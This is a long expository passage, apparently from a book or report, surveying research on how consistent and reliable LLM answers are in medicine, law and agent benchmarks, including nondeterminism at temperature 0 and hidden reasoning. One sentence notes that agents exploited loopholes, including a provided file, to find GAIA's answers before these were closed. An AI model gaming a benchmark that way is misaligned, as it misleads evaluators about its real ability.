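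Smaller changes to the instructions can matter too. Harada (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Output Variability and Structured-Output Integrity in Local Open Large Language Models*, tested three small open models on six invented emergencies, using 21 versions of the instructions that differed in politeness, urgency and length, among other things. At each of three stages, the model assigned probabilities to ten diagnoses and eight actions. The probabilities for actions shifted more than those for diagnoses in every model and setting. At the last stage, the most probable action differed from the one under the neutral prompt in 25 to 58 percent of comparisons.

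Those percentages probably overstate the danger. Oxygen, antibiotics and close monitoring can all be right for the same patient, so putting a different one first doesn't necessarily change the care. The models also ran with some randomness, so a few answers would have switched even without any rewording. The contrast between diagnoses and actions matters more, because a physician who checks only that the diagnosis stays the same may miss a change in the treatment.

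### Steady answers of uneven quality

In all five runs, Gemini 2.0 Flash advised against discharging the pneumonia patient, and it consistently misapplied the definition of acute kidney injury. The standard criteria require creatinine to rise by at least 0.3 within two days, or to one and a half times its baseline within a week. The patient's creatinine had risen by 0.25. Keeping him another day was defensible, but the model's reason was wrong, and asking again would have produced the same error.

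Shyr and colleagues looked for a link between consistency and accuracy on a larger scale. They ran three models 100 times on each of 518 exam questions and 90 real cases of rare disease, with each of five prompts that called for different styles of diagnostic reasoning, for a total of 912,000 responses. A program converted each response into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and the repeatability score was the average similarity between pairs of runs. Neither repeatability nor reproducibility correlated with diagnostic accuracy. Llama 3.2-1B, a very small model designed to run on little computing power, was the most consistent in meaning when the prompt changed.

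Similarity of meaning is a crude way to compare decisions, though. The program can rate two long responses about the same patient as similar even if one ends in "restart" and the other in "do not restart". This might also explain the odd result that responses varied less on the rare diseases than on the exam questions. Shyr and colleagues suggest that the detail in real cases narrows what a model can plausibly write, but the responses may also score as similar just because they repeat the same details.

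Answers to dental questions showed a similar pattern. In *Examiner stratification reveals clinically relevant variability in large language model answers*, Alqahtani, Algarni and colleagues (2026) put 50 patients' questions about root canal treatment to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, six times each at daily intervals. Answer length stayed stable for all three models. Gemini's answers stayed closest in meaning, although their wording varied more. But quality differed between models, and all four examiners scored GPT-4o lowest. A patient who asked GPT-4o the same question six times could have taken the similarity of its answers as a sign of quality.

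The examiners agreed on that ranking, but their agreement about individual answers was close to zero. This may be because they had no joint training in the scoring scheme, or because each model's answers were so similar in quality that there were few differences to agree on.

A consistent model may also lean in one direction on close calls. *Applications of large language models in tumor boards* (Konzmann, Henkel and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 31 studies of tumour boards, the meetings where specialists decide together on cancer treatment. In one study, ChatGPT-4 matched the experts on clear-cut brain tumours but systematically recommended too much treatment for intermediate ones.

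### Repeats with newer models

Landon and colleagues tested models from early 2025, and later ones might be more consistent. In *Why large language models' clinical reasoning fails* (2026), Modi, Krull and colleagues altered physician-checked cancer cases in 355 ways and gave them to GPT-5 and two open medical models. Changing only the prompt's format shifted cancer-staging accuracy by over 50 percent. Models also assigned a definite stage to cases that lacked the information needed to determine it. Modi and colleagues report these failures for the three models as a group, so GPT-5 alone may have done better.

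*Feasibility and Concordance of a Large Language Model (ChatGPT-5)* (2026) is a more direct successor to Landon and colleagues' experiment. In it, ChatGPT-5 repeatedly proposed treatment for 242 women with gynaecological cancers. Its recommendations were fully consistent in only 37 percent of cases. In the other 152, at least one clinically meaningful part changed, most often the choice of drug treatment, followed by surgery. A treatment plan contains several decisions and all of them had to match, which helps explain why this result looks far worse than the earlier models'. If a plan had five independent parts and each stayed the same 82 percent of the time, the whole plan would stay the same 37 percent of the time.

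What the model leaves out also varies from run to run. Ma, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of a large language model for clinician-facing preoperative cost-communication preparation*, had ChatGPT-5.5 list what a surgeon should discuss about costs before a knee replacement. They ran it three times for each of 24 patients. Of the 180 points that experts considered necessary, 70 percent appeared in all three lists. A surgeon who has only one list can't see what another run would have added.

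*New Model, Old Risks* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-5 on 500 emergency cases, using 32 different social and demographic labels for the patients. GPT-5's decisions about urgency, tests and treatment varied with the label, and it showed no improvement over GPT-4o.

Other results are more reassuring. In *Role prompting modulates linguistic style but not clinical decision structure* (2026), GPT-5 used the vocabulary of a surgeon or an oncologist when assigned that role, but its agreement with a tumour board stayed between 78 and 87 percent under all six prompt designs. Its answers for individual patients may still have changed, since two prompts can each match the board 80 percent of the time on partly different patients. Even so, the result is evidence that not every change of prompt disrupts the model's decisions.

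GPT-5 was also consistent when it appraised research papers. *Artificial intelligence can match domain experts in evidence extraction and critical appraisal* (2026) reports that GPT-5 answered eight questions about one paper 30 times, with 92.5 percent stability. Its answers to six of the questions never changed. All 18 inconsistent answers were to the other two questions, where they made up 30 percent of the responses, so even here the average obscured how much the answers to those two varied.

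Newer models may mention uncertainty in an explanation but give an answer that doesn't reflect it. *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering* (2026) describes asking GPT-5 whether fixing the shoulder blade in place helps people with muscular dystrophy to use their arms. The model's explanation included the fact that no randomised trials existed, but its answer was "yes" when it should have been "no evidence". A physician who read only the answer would have missed the uncertainty.

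Ordinary users can't easily run a clean test of repeatability. Ma and colleagues could not record which version of ChatGPT-5.5 had answered or at what temperature, because the website disclosed neither. *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology* reports that ChatGPT's default setting for GPT-5.2 sends each question to either an "Instant" or a "Thinking" variant without showing the user which. A physician who enters the same question twice may therefore get answers from two different variants.

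## Five hundred legal disputes put to the same model twenty times

Lawyers face the same problem that Landon and colleagues found with hospital questions, and the main legal test of it is much larger. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) put 500 disputes to three models, 20 times each. They used the developers' interface, which let them fix settings that a chat website hides, and set the temperature to 0. The models still named different winners from one run to the next on many of the disputes, although a model at that setting should always name the same one.

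Each dispute comes from a decision of a US federal court of appeals, one level below the Supreme Court. Three judges usually hear such an appeal, and Blair-Stanek and Van Durme used only cases in which one of the three dissented. They dropped very short opinions, which tend to be decided on simple procedural points, and very long ones, which are hard to summarise. They also left out disputes under state law, because that law differs from state to state.

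OpenAI's o1 condensed each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of the best arguments for each side. It was told to make the two sides equally strong and not to hint at how the court had ruled. It also changed the names, since the models had almost certainly seen the published opinions in training. The questions average 665 words and include an instruction to think step by step about which party should prevail. The answers were often long, so the model then received a second request to name only the winner.

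### How often the winner changed

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme calculated stability as the share of runs that gave the more common answer, which is how Landon and colleagues calculated consistency. If 14 of the 20 answers favour one party and 6 favour the other, stability is 70 percent. They called a model unstable on a question if even one of the 20 answers differed from the rest.

| Model | Unstable questions, of 500 | Answers that matched the court's ruling |
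|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53 (10.6%) | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 215 (43.0%) | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 252 (50.4%) | 46.4% |

The definition is strict, since a 19-to-1 split counts the same as an even one. Two runs picked at random disagree 10 percent of the time with a 19-to-1 split and 53 percent of the time with an even split. GPT-4o and Gemini had a disproportionate number of questions just under 100 percent stability, so a lawyer who asked either model the same question twice would see far fewer reversals than the table might suggest. But 20 runs also miss some instability. A model that names the other party in 5 percent of runs will give 20 matching answers 36 percent of the time.

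The models were mostly unstable on different questions. All three were unstable on 24 of the 500, compared with the 11 or 12 we would expect if their instability were independent. The correlations between their stability scores were very low, from 0.12 to 0.18, so whether one model is unstable on a question is a poor guide to whether another will be. The 24 questions came from many areas of law, including criminal law, social security and bankruptcy. Only Gemini was less stable on longer questions, and only slightly. A lawyer therefore can't easily learn which kinds of question to distrust.

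### Accuracy near chance

All three models matched the court's ruling about half the time. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme report that GPT-4o and Claude did slightly better than chance and Gemini slightly worse, with a margin of error of about one percentage point. But that margin is correct only if each model's 10,000 answers are independent, and they consist of twenty answers to each of 500 disputes. Based on 500 separate disputes, the margin is closer to four points, and none of the three models is clearly better or worse than chance.

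This result is weaker evidence against the models than it seems, because professional judges had split on every case and an answer that agreed with the dissenting judge counted as wrong. The judges also had the full record and both sides' briefs, while the models had five paragraphs written to make the sides look equally strong. We can infer little from the result about how models would do on routine legal questions.

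The study shows the limits of checking an answer with a second model. GPT-4o and Claude agreed with each other on 79 percent of answers. Since one of them must be right whenever they disagree, the figures in the table imply that when they agreed, they matched the court only about 54 percent of the time, so their agreement was almost no evidence that an answer was right. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest that similar training may push the models towards the same answers, or that o1's summaries may have favoured one side despite the instructions.

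### Sound arguments for opposite sides

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme had a legal expert review pairs of answers in which the same model had favoured opposite parties on the same question. The expert found no unsound legal analysis, such as a misread precedent, in any of them. In each pair, the two answers just gave different weight to the arguments or interests.

One of the 24 questions concerns a Colorado law on criminal justice records. The law denied access to anyone who planned to use the records to advertise directly to people facing traffic and alcohol charges. Two law partners and the director of a recovery programme argued that this violated their freedom of speech. The outcome depends partly on whether the restriction goes further than necessary to serve the state's interest, which is a vague standard. The models found that the law met this standard when they sided with Colorado and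 failed it when they sided with the advertisers. GPT-4o's stability on this question was 60 percent, Claude's 55 percent and Gemini's 50 percent.

The paper doesn't report how many pairs the expert read. The result also depends partly on how the prompts were written, because each one supplied the strongest arguments for both sides, and a model could produce a respectable analysis by adopting either set. The review therefore doesn't show that the models reason well about law in general. The result is still a problem for a lawyer who reads one answer, because that answer contains no mistake to find and no sign that the next run might favour the other party.

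In *Caveat Lector*, Mik (2024) argues that many legal questions have more than one defensible answer, and that fluent text discourages lawyers from checking what they read. A senior lawyer who knows commercial speech law would recognise the Colorado case as a close call whatever the model wrote, but a junior lawyer might take a confident page of analysis as a sign that the law is settled.

### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee one answer

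At temperature 0 the software makes no random draw, so any variation has to come from the scores that the model computes for each token. It starts with the way computers add. A computer keeps only a limited number of digits for each number and rounds off the rest. If it kept three digits, 1,230 + 23.4 would come to 1,250 and not 1,253.4. Because of this rounding, the order of addition can change the total. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025 by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives an extreme example:

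(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the first line, 0.1 is too small to change a number as large as 1 followed by 20 zeros, so it disappears before the subtraction. In the second, the two huge numbers cancel first, so 0.1 remains.

A model's scores come from a very large number of such sums, and the order of addition depends on how busy the server is. To save time, a server processes requests from different users together in a batch. With a large batch, each processor core can work out whole sums. With a small batch, some cores would sit idle, so the software may split one sum between several cores and then add up their partial totals. That changes the order of addition, which slightly changes the rounding. Other users' requests affect the answer only through the size of the batch, which the user can neither see nor control.

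Most of these differences are harmless, because the most likely token usually scores well above the next one. But if two tokens have scores of 8.0001 and 8.0000, a rounding difference can reverse their order, and the software then picks the other token. The model bases each later token on the text so far, so the two answers can increasingly diverge. This can happen at many points in a legal analysis of several hundred words.

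Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the open model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Both are true, so a count of different texts overstates how often the substance changes. But when a legal question forces a choice between two parties, choosing the other party does change the substance of the answer.

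Many engineers had instead blamed the unpredictable order in which parallel processors finish their work. Thinking Machines Lab tested this by repeating one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same chip, and the result never changed. But when the company ran the same kind of calculation on a single row alone and then on a full batch containing that row, the results for the row differed.

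Eight months earlier, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme had listed the order of addition, differences in hardware and changing server loads as possible causes. They couldn't check, because all three models are proprietary. Batch size probably explains a good part of the inconsistency they saw, but requests may also have gone to different kinds of hardware.

Choosing an exact version of a commercial model doesn't remove the problem either. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) describes a test in which Gemini 2.5 Pro judged which of two answers was better for each of 50 prompts, repeating each judgment ten times at temperature 0. It gave the same verdict all ten times for 40 of the prompts. For the other ten, two runs on the same prompt disagreed about a third of the time. Yet the same contestant won overall in every rerun, so a published ranking would have looked stable.

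### What identical text costs

The fix is to make the software add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. When Thinking Machines Lab did this, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. The fix also made the software slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds with an improved version.

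LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reports a later, faster version, which slows SGLang, an open-source program for running models, by an average of 34 percent. A lawyer would hardly notice if an answer took 40 seconds instead of 30, but a company that serves millions of users would need about a third more computing power for the same traffic, which is a strong reason to leave the fix switched off. LMSYS recommended it mainly for debugging and reproducible research. At the time, the fix didn't support mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token.

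### Changes that users seldom hear about

So far the same model has answered every time. But users often can't be sure which model is answering, because ChatGPT may send a question to either of two variants, and providers may update a model without changing its name.

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme named the exact version of each of the three models they tested, but they warn that the companies develop these models privately and that others may not be able to reproduce the results.

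Services that sit between the user and the model can also hide settings that affect the answers. For *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), the researchers reached GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 through a service run by Kaggle, a data science platform. The service sets the temperature and the seed (a number that fixes the sequence of random choices) and doesn't report either. The researchers initially reused some replies from a pilot, most of them obtained through an earlier form of the connection. When they asked those questions again, the scores changed for between 7 and 12 of each model's 1,152 items, or about 1 percent at most. The changes didn't affect their conclusions, but they had to repeat the requests to find that out.

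Some services also offer a name that always points to the newest version of a model. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) used one, "jev-latest", for a model called Jev, and didn't record which version answered in its main runs. In a separate check on the same day, the researchers logged the version, which few lawyers would think to do, and found the same one for all 2,250 requests.

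Researchers sometimes guard against model updates by working quickly. Gökçay Canpolat, Baş Aksu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Performance and Workup Efficiency of Large Language Models in Secondary Hypertension*, asked three models all their questions on one day, 17 February 2026. This makes the comparison between the models fairer, but it doesn't show whether they still behaved the same way in July, when the study appeared. The researchers also asked each question only once, reasoning that clinicians usually do the same.

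If a client or a court asks months later why a lawyer relied on the model's answer, putting the question to the model again may produce a different answer, and nobody will be able to tell whether the model, the service or the rounding caused the difference. A saved copy of the question and answer at least proves what the lawyer read at the time.

### Clear rules and close calls

Newer models can be extremely consistent on legal questions that have a definite answer. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, gave GPT-5 the file of an invented car accident and asked whether Kansas or Nebraska law governed the damages. Kansas caps damages for harms such as pain and suffering at $250,000, while Nebraska has no cap. A Wyoming court must apply the law of the state where the accident happened. A South Dakota court must apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to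 the case, which *Silicon Formalism* takes to be the state where both parties live.

Posner and Saran ran eight versions of the case file 25 times each. Some versions had a more sympathetic plaintiff, and others had a more sympathetic defendant. GPT-5 gave the expected answer in all 200 runs, and Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100 percent. In an earlier experiment with the same case, about half of 61 federal judges gave the expected answer.

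GPT-5 did this at a temperature of 1.0, the only setting available, so its wording would have varied from run to run. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme had seen a hint of the same thing with o1, which also runs only at 1.0. Of the 50 questions they gave it, o1 was unstable on 14, or 28 percent, so it was probably steadier than GPT-4o at temperature 0. Stability seems to depend more on how close the legal question is than on the temperature. If the law clearly favours one side, many differently worded chains of reasoning lead to the same result.

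Jev's verdicts fit this explanation. The model decides whether a piece of work meets a grading criterion and gives a probability for its verdict. When the researchers ran it five times on the same material, every verdict that changed had an average probability between 40 and 60 percent.

Consistency also depends heavily on the type of task. National Law Review's *Same Question, Different Answers* (2025) reports on a study that ran legal tasks 1,000 times each on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, with settings chosen to make the output as consistent as possible. The table shows the range across the four models.

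| Task | Consistency, complex version | Consistency, simpler version |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions on legal knowledge | 97–100% | 97–100% |
| Applying the law to new facts | 17–61% | 62–92% |
| Finding and citing authorities | below 26% | 21–75% |

Two answers counted as consistent only if both the reasoning and the outcome matched. This is a much stricter test than naming the same winner, so the low figures don't mean that the models often changed their conclusions. The models were more consistent on simpler tasks such as multiple-choice questions, but lawyers rarely need help with those. The article recommends splitting a long request into separate questions. The right-hand column suggests that this would help, though the simpler tasks it covers were not parts of the longer ones.

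Tests from 2026 gave mixed results. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had three models each grade 15 answers from the Thai bar exam three times at temperature 0. The study measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Each model's agreement with its own grades was 0.998 for Claude 4.6 Opus, 0.945 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.877 for GPT-5.4 Pro. These figures are high, but a grader works from a finished essay and doesn't have to decide who wins a dispute.

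Extracting the issues from a court judgment was less consistent. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) compares two runs of one model on 50 judgments. The first run found 78 legal issues and the second found 83, but only 63 appeared in both. A lawyer who used the first run as a checklist would have missed 20 issues that the second listed, although some of those may have been points that the first run had divided up differently.

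None of these tests ran newer models on disputes that divided a court. GPT-5's perfect record on the car accident is weak evidence of how it would handle the Colorado records law, where the legal standard is vague.

### What a lawyer would gain from identical output

If providers switched on the fix for batch size, two associates who typed the same question into the same version of a model with the same settings would get the same memo. A partner could rerun a question to check where an answer came from. Both would be useful, and *Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein, 2026) treats reproducibility as one of the conditions that models must meet before judges use them to interpret contracts or statutes.

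However, the guarantee would cover only identical text, and any change in wording alters the scores. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) found that small changes to a question's format could reverse models' judgements about the ordinary meaning of legal language. Two clients with the same legal problem could therefore still get opposite advice if their questions were worded differently.

A model can give the same answer every time and still be wrong. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) took real contracts, hid one clause in each and asked models to work out from the rest what the parties had agreed. In one contract dispute, a tea company told its bottle supplier that it expected to need 110,000 extra bottles, then refused to take them. The hidden clause made the tea company liable for stock produced on the basis of a forecast. The models consistently failed on this contract, so asking again would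 have made a lawyer more confident in the wrong answer.

Identical output could even remove a useful warning. When a model names one party in 14 runs and the other in 6, a lawyer who asks several times has a good chance of discovering that the question is close. If the model always returned the same text, all 20 answers would favor the same side. Something like this may have happened with the car accident. Posner and Saran are not certain that South Dakota's standard requires the law of the state where both parties live, and they suggest that some judges who departed from it were using the discretion it gives them. GPT-5's 100 matching answers under that standard show no sign of this doubt.

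Users can make a model's answers repeatable without losing the variation. SGLang lets the user attach a seed to each request, so that the same question and seed produce the same text even at temperatures above 0. A lawyer could ask the model a question under 20 different seeds, see how the answers split, and keep the seeds so that a colleague could reproduce every answer. This would require access to the software and an unchanged copy of the model, which a lawyer using a commercial chat service doesn't have.

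## Whether more capable models are also steadier

Landon and colleagues, like Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, found instability in models that newer ones have since replaced, so it might fade as models improve. Rabanser and colleagues checked this in 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They found that reliability improved only a little over that period, while accuracy climbed steadily.

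The models worked as agents on two benchmarks. One was GAIA, with 165 questions that require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. The other was τ-bench, which simulates an airline's customer service desk where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest.

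### Four dimensions from safety engineering

Engineers in safety-critical industries don't judge a system by its average success. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires flight-critical software to run the same way every time and aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission models thousands of ways in which a reactor could fail. Rabanser and colleagues found four concerns that several such industries share and turned them into tests for agents.

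| Dimension | Question | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way when nothing has changed? | Run each task five times and compare outcomes, steps and costs |
| Robustness | Does it still work when conditions change? | Reword the instructions, make tools fail, change details such as date formats |
| Predictability | Can it tell when it is likely to fail? | Ask for its confidence, from 0 to 100, after each task |
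| Safety | How much harm do its failures do? | Have GPT-4o search the record for broken rules and grade their severity |

Two agents with the same accuracy can differ greatly on these dimensions. In one of the paper's invented examples, two file-management agents both succeed on 80 percent of tasks. One sometimes puts a file in the wrong folder, while the other has permanently deleted documents from a shared drive.

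### What the consistency formula rewards

The outcome consistency score C, introduced earlier with models A and B, is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed.

| Share of runs that succeed (p) | 2p − 1 | Score for the task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | −1 | 1 |

If an airline's agent should approve a refund but does so in only three runs out of five, it scores 0.04 on that task. If it wrongly denies the refund every time, it scores 1, because squaring removes the minus sign. The formula is designed this way because it measures whether a user could predict the outcome. An airline that knows its agent always mishandles a certain kind of refund can send those requests to its staff.

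The airline has to discover that pattern first, though, and it can't tell from the consistency score alone whether an agent is steadily right or wrong. On Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, an agent with 12.9 percent accuracy has an outcome consistency of 0.84, the same as three agents with accuracies between 68 and 80 percent.

The score, C, can be converted into the share of pairs of runs on the same task in which one run succeeds and the other fails. With five runs per task, that share is five eighths of (1 − C). GPT-5.5 scored 0.60 on GAIA, so 25 percent of its pairs ended differently. It scored 0.83 on τ-bench, which gives 11 percent.

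Scores were lower in the first version of the paper. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains that the original formula gave zero to any task on which the five runs did not all agree, so four successes out of five scored 0 instead of 0.36. The final version corrected this and closed several loopholes that let agents find GAIA's answers, including one in a file they had been given access to. The overall conclusion stayed the same after both corrections.

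### Where reliability improved and where it did not

Outcome consistency remained modest, and the newest models did not reliably improve on both benchmarks. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order, and their costs varied widely between runs, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task.

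Most agents still performed well when tools failed or data formats changed, but rewording the instructions could lower their accuracy. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, while several lost a lot on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this is because τ-bench allows only a few sensible actions, whereas on GAIA a slightly different reading of the question can lead to an entirely different web search.

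Models became better calibrated, but their ability to distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones improved only on τ-bench. The newest models also broke fewer rules than older ones, though wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

The pages Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* show how unevenly one company's models progressed.

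| Measure on τ-bench | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Share of accuracy kept after rewording | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Discrimination (0.5 is guessing) | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Share of tasks with no rule broken | 0.95 | 0.94 |

Accuracy, discrimination and resistance to rewording all rose substantially. Outcome consistency also rose, but the increase could easily be chance. It was about the size you would get if one or two of the 26 tasks had gone from four successes in five to five in five. Princeton reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors on GAIA.

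### How much of the lag comes from the measure

The overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, predictability and robustness. Rabanser and colleagues leave out safety because averaging it in could hide a rare disaster. They acknowledge that the choice of measures and weights is subjective. That choice matters a good deal here because outcome consistency makes up only a ninth of the total, the same share as consistency of costs, which a physician asking about a patient has little reason to care about.

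Robustness makes up a third of the reliability score, and every agent on Princeton's combined leaderboard already scores between 0.84 and 0.99 on it, so it has little room to rise. Reliability would therefore tend to improve more slowly than accuracy whatever the developers did. One way to allow for this is to compare how far agents fall short of a perfect score. From the agent ranked last for reliability to the agent ranked first, the error rate falls by 70 percent, from 83 to 25 percent, and the shortfall in reliability falls by 58 percent, from 0.31 to 0.13. Reliability still lags behind accuracy on this comparison, but by much less than the paper's charts suggest.

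The consistency formula also penalises some real progress. If an old model always fails a task and a new one succeeds four times in five, the task's consistency score falls from 1 to 0.36, although most users would prefer the new model. This may partly explain why small models look so steady.

Some of the variation that the score counts is harmless. A model can consult the same cases in a different order for two research memos and reach the same conclusion, with no harm to the lawyer. Rabanser and colleagues accept this and suggest leaving out consistency of steps where it doesn't matter. They add that users want variety when brainstorming.

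It is less clear how far the results apply to a doctor's single question. A single answer ought to be steadier than an agent's work, which may take dozens of steps, any of which can go wrong. But the researchers set the temperature to 0 wherever the model allowed it, and a doctor using a chat product usually gets more randomness. They also argue that inconsistency is merely annoying when a person reviews the output before acting on it. That is true of a programmer who can run the code, but doubtful for a physician who asked because they didn't know the answer.

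Greater accuracy might eventually make models reliable, since a model that was always right would also be perfectly consistent. But in *New Paper*, an essay on the first version of the paper, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that accuracy would have to reach 99.9 to 99.999 percent before this was enough for unattended, high-stakes work. They admit that if the trend continued in a straight line, agents would be perfectly reliable in three years. They expect slower progress because they think each tenfold cut in unreliability will be about as hard as the one before.

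### Repeated runs of the newest models

The newest models on Princeton's tracker are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since released stronger ones. Other researchers have run later models repeatedly, usually measuring the share of tasks on which every run succeeds. Failing a task on every run raises a model's outcome consistency but not this share.

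Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave models 507 business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim, and ran each task 20 times. The last column of the table, calculated from the other two, shows how often the model succeeded on the tasks it did not complete every time.

| Model | Average success | Tasks with 20 successes in 20 runs | Average success on the remaining tasks |
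|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 22.0% | 51% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% | 21% |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% | 48% |

GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher average success rate than GPT-6 Astra, but Astra had more than twice as many tasks that it completed on every attempt. Astra resembles model A from the first section, because it nearly always completes many tasks and usually fails others. Sol is closer to model B. A company that chose by average success would have picked Sol, which is much harder to predict.

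A model that succeeds at a task 95 percent of the time would still usually fail at least once in twenty attempts, so requiring twenty successes out of twenty is a severe test. Another language model played the customer, and its replies could also vary, so not all of the variation came from the agents.

Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) found much smaller losses in *APIFlow-Bench*, which ran 19 models five times on each of 467 tasks that involved sending requests to other software. The leading models' share of tasks solved in all five runs was only 1.8 to 3.8 percentage points below their average success rate, compared with 14.6 points for GPT-5 mini and 26.3 for GPT-5.4 mini. All the models solved between 85 and 92 percent of the tasks at least once, but the share they solved every time ranged from 42 to 86 percent.

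This result is compatible with the finding that small models are often as consistent as large ones, because Rabanser and colleagues' score gives an agent credit for failing consistently and this one does not. Many of the tasks were also easy, and a model that almost always succeeds has little room to vary.

*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) reports a similar pattern for agents that trace faults to their causes. It compares a weaker model, Luna, with a stronger one, Sol, over three runs. The share of cases solved at least once was only 2 to 7 percentage points higher with Sol. But the share solved in some runs and not in others fell from 32–36 percent with Luna to 7–8 percent with Sol, so Sol's main advantage was that it repeated its successes.

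*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that newer models repeated their successes more often than older ones on tests of mathematics, programming, cybersecurity and general knowledge. There was no clear gain on HealthBench, the medical test.

Even the best models are still not dependable on hard technical work. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), which tested models on 17 engineering problems, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score for succeeding three times in a row, at 78.8 percent.

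More capable models are therefore usually steadier in the way that matters most to users, because they more often succeed on every attempt at a task. These results are compatible with the finding that reliability lags behind accuracy, since a model that succeeds more often will also more often succeed several times in a row. They suggest that the lag is smaller for well-defined tasks than for open-ended ones, but nobody has yet shown that it is shrinking in medicine.

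### What a buyer could learn from a profile

Suppose a law firm is choosing between the two agents that Princeton ranks highest for reliability on GAIA.

| Measure on GAIA | Ranked first | Ranked second |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 68.5% | 73.3% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Discrimination | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Share of accuracy kept after rewording | 0.77 | 0.96 |

The second agent has the better average. But the first agent's confidence is much better at separating right answers from wrong ones, so a firm that checked only the doubtful answers would catch more errors with the first agent. Rewording, however, would cut the first agent's accuracy to about 53 percent, compared with 70 percent for the second. The first agent might suit a firm that sends every request through a fixed form it has tested, but the second is probably the better choice if the lawyers type questions in their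 own words.

A buyer should also check how often and how severely a model breaks rules, not only its combined safety score. GPT-5.5 scored 0.96 for safety on τ-bench, but Princeton's detailed figures show that it broke a rule on 6 percent of tasks. The average severity of those violations was 0.6, on a scale where 0.5 is medium and 1 is high. For an airline, a violation might be a wrong refund, which it can correct, but a law firm could not take back a document that its agent sent to the wrong party.

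The same model can also have very different profiles on different kinds of work, as GPT-5.5 did on the two benchmarks. Neither benchmark resembles the work of a hospital ward or a law office, and Rabanser and colleagues advise organisations to build tests from their own data. A hospital could take 50 questions that its specialists have already settled and run each one five times to see how consistent the model's answers are and which kinds of question it gets wrong every time.

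## What written reasoning leaves out, and what readers miss in it

Asking a model the same question twenty times shows how consistent its answer is, but not what produced it. To find that out, a doctor or lawyer might read the model's written reasoning. Most current models work through a problem in words before they answer. They restate the question, try an approach, check intermediate results and sometimes start again. A reader who followed that work could in principle find the step that went wrong.

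Users can easily confuse three kinds of text. Raw reasoning is everything the model writes before its answer. A summary, which another model may write, condenses that reasoning. An explanation is part of the answer. In Landon and colleagues' experiment, the reasons o1 gave for a transfusion were an explanation, and its raw reasoning was hidden.

### What the main products show

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all withhold the raw reasoning of the models they host, even from developers who pay to build products on them. Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking* says that no setting returns it. Developers can request a summary written by a different model. On recent models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, those who don't request one receive an empty field.

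OpenAI does not return the text of its models' reasoning, which its guide for GPT-6.2 describes as opaque. OpenAI's older guide for GPT-5.5, *Reasoning models*, says developers can request a summary. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes the same arrangement for the Gemini 3 series.

Some Chinese developers let users see their models' reasoning. DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* describes an interface that returns the full reasoning alongside the answer. *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought* (Conklin and North, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 also expose theirs.

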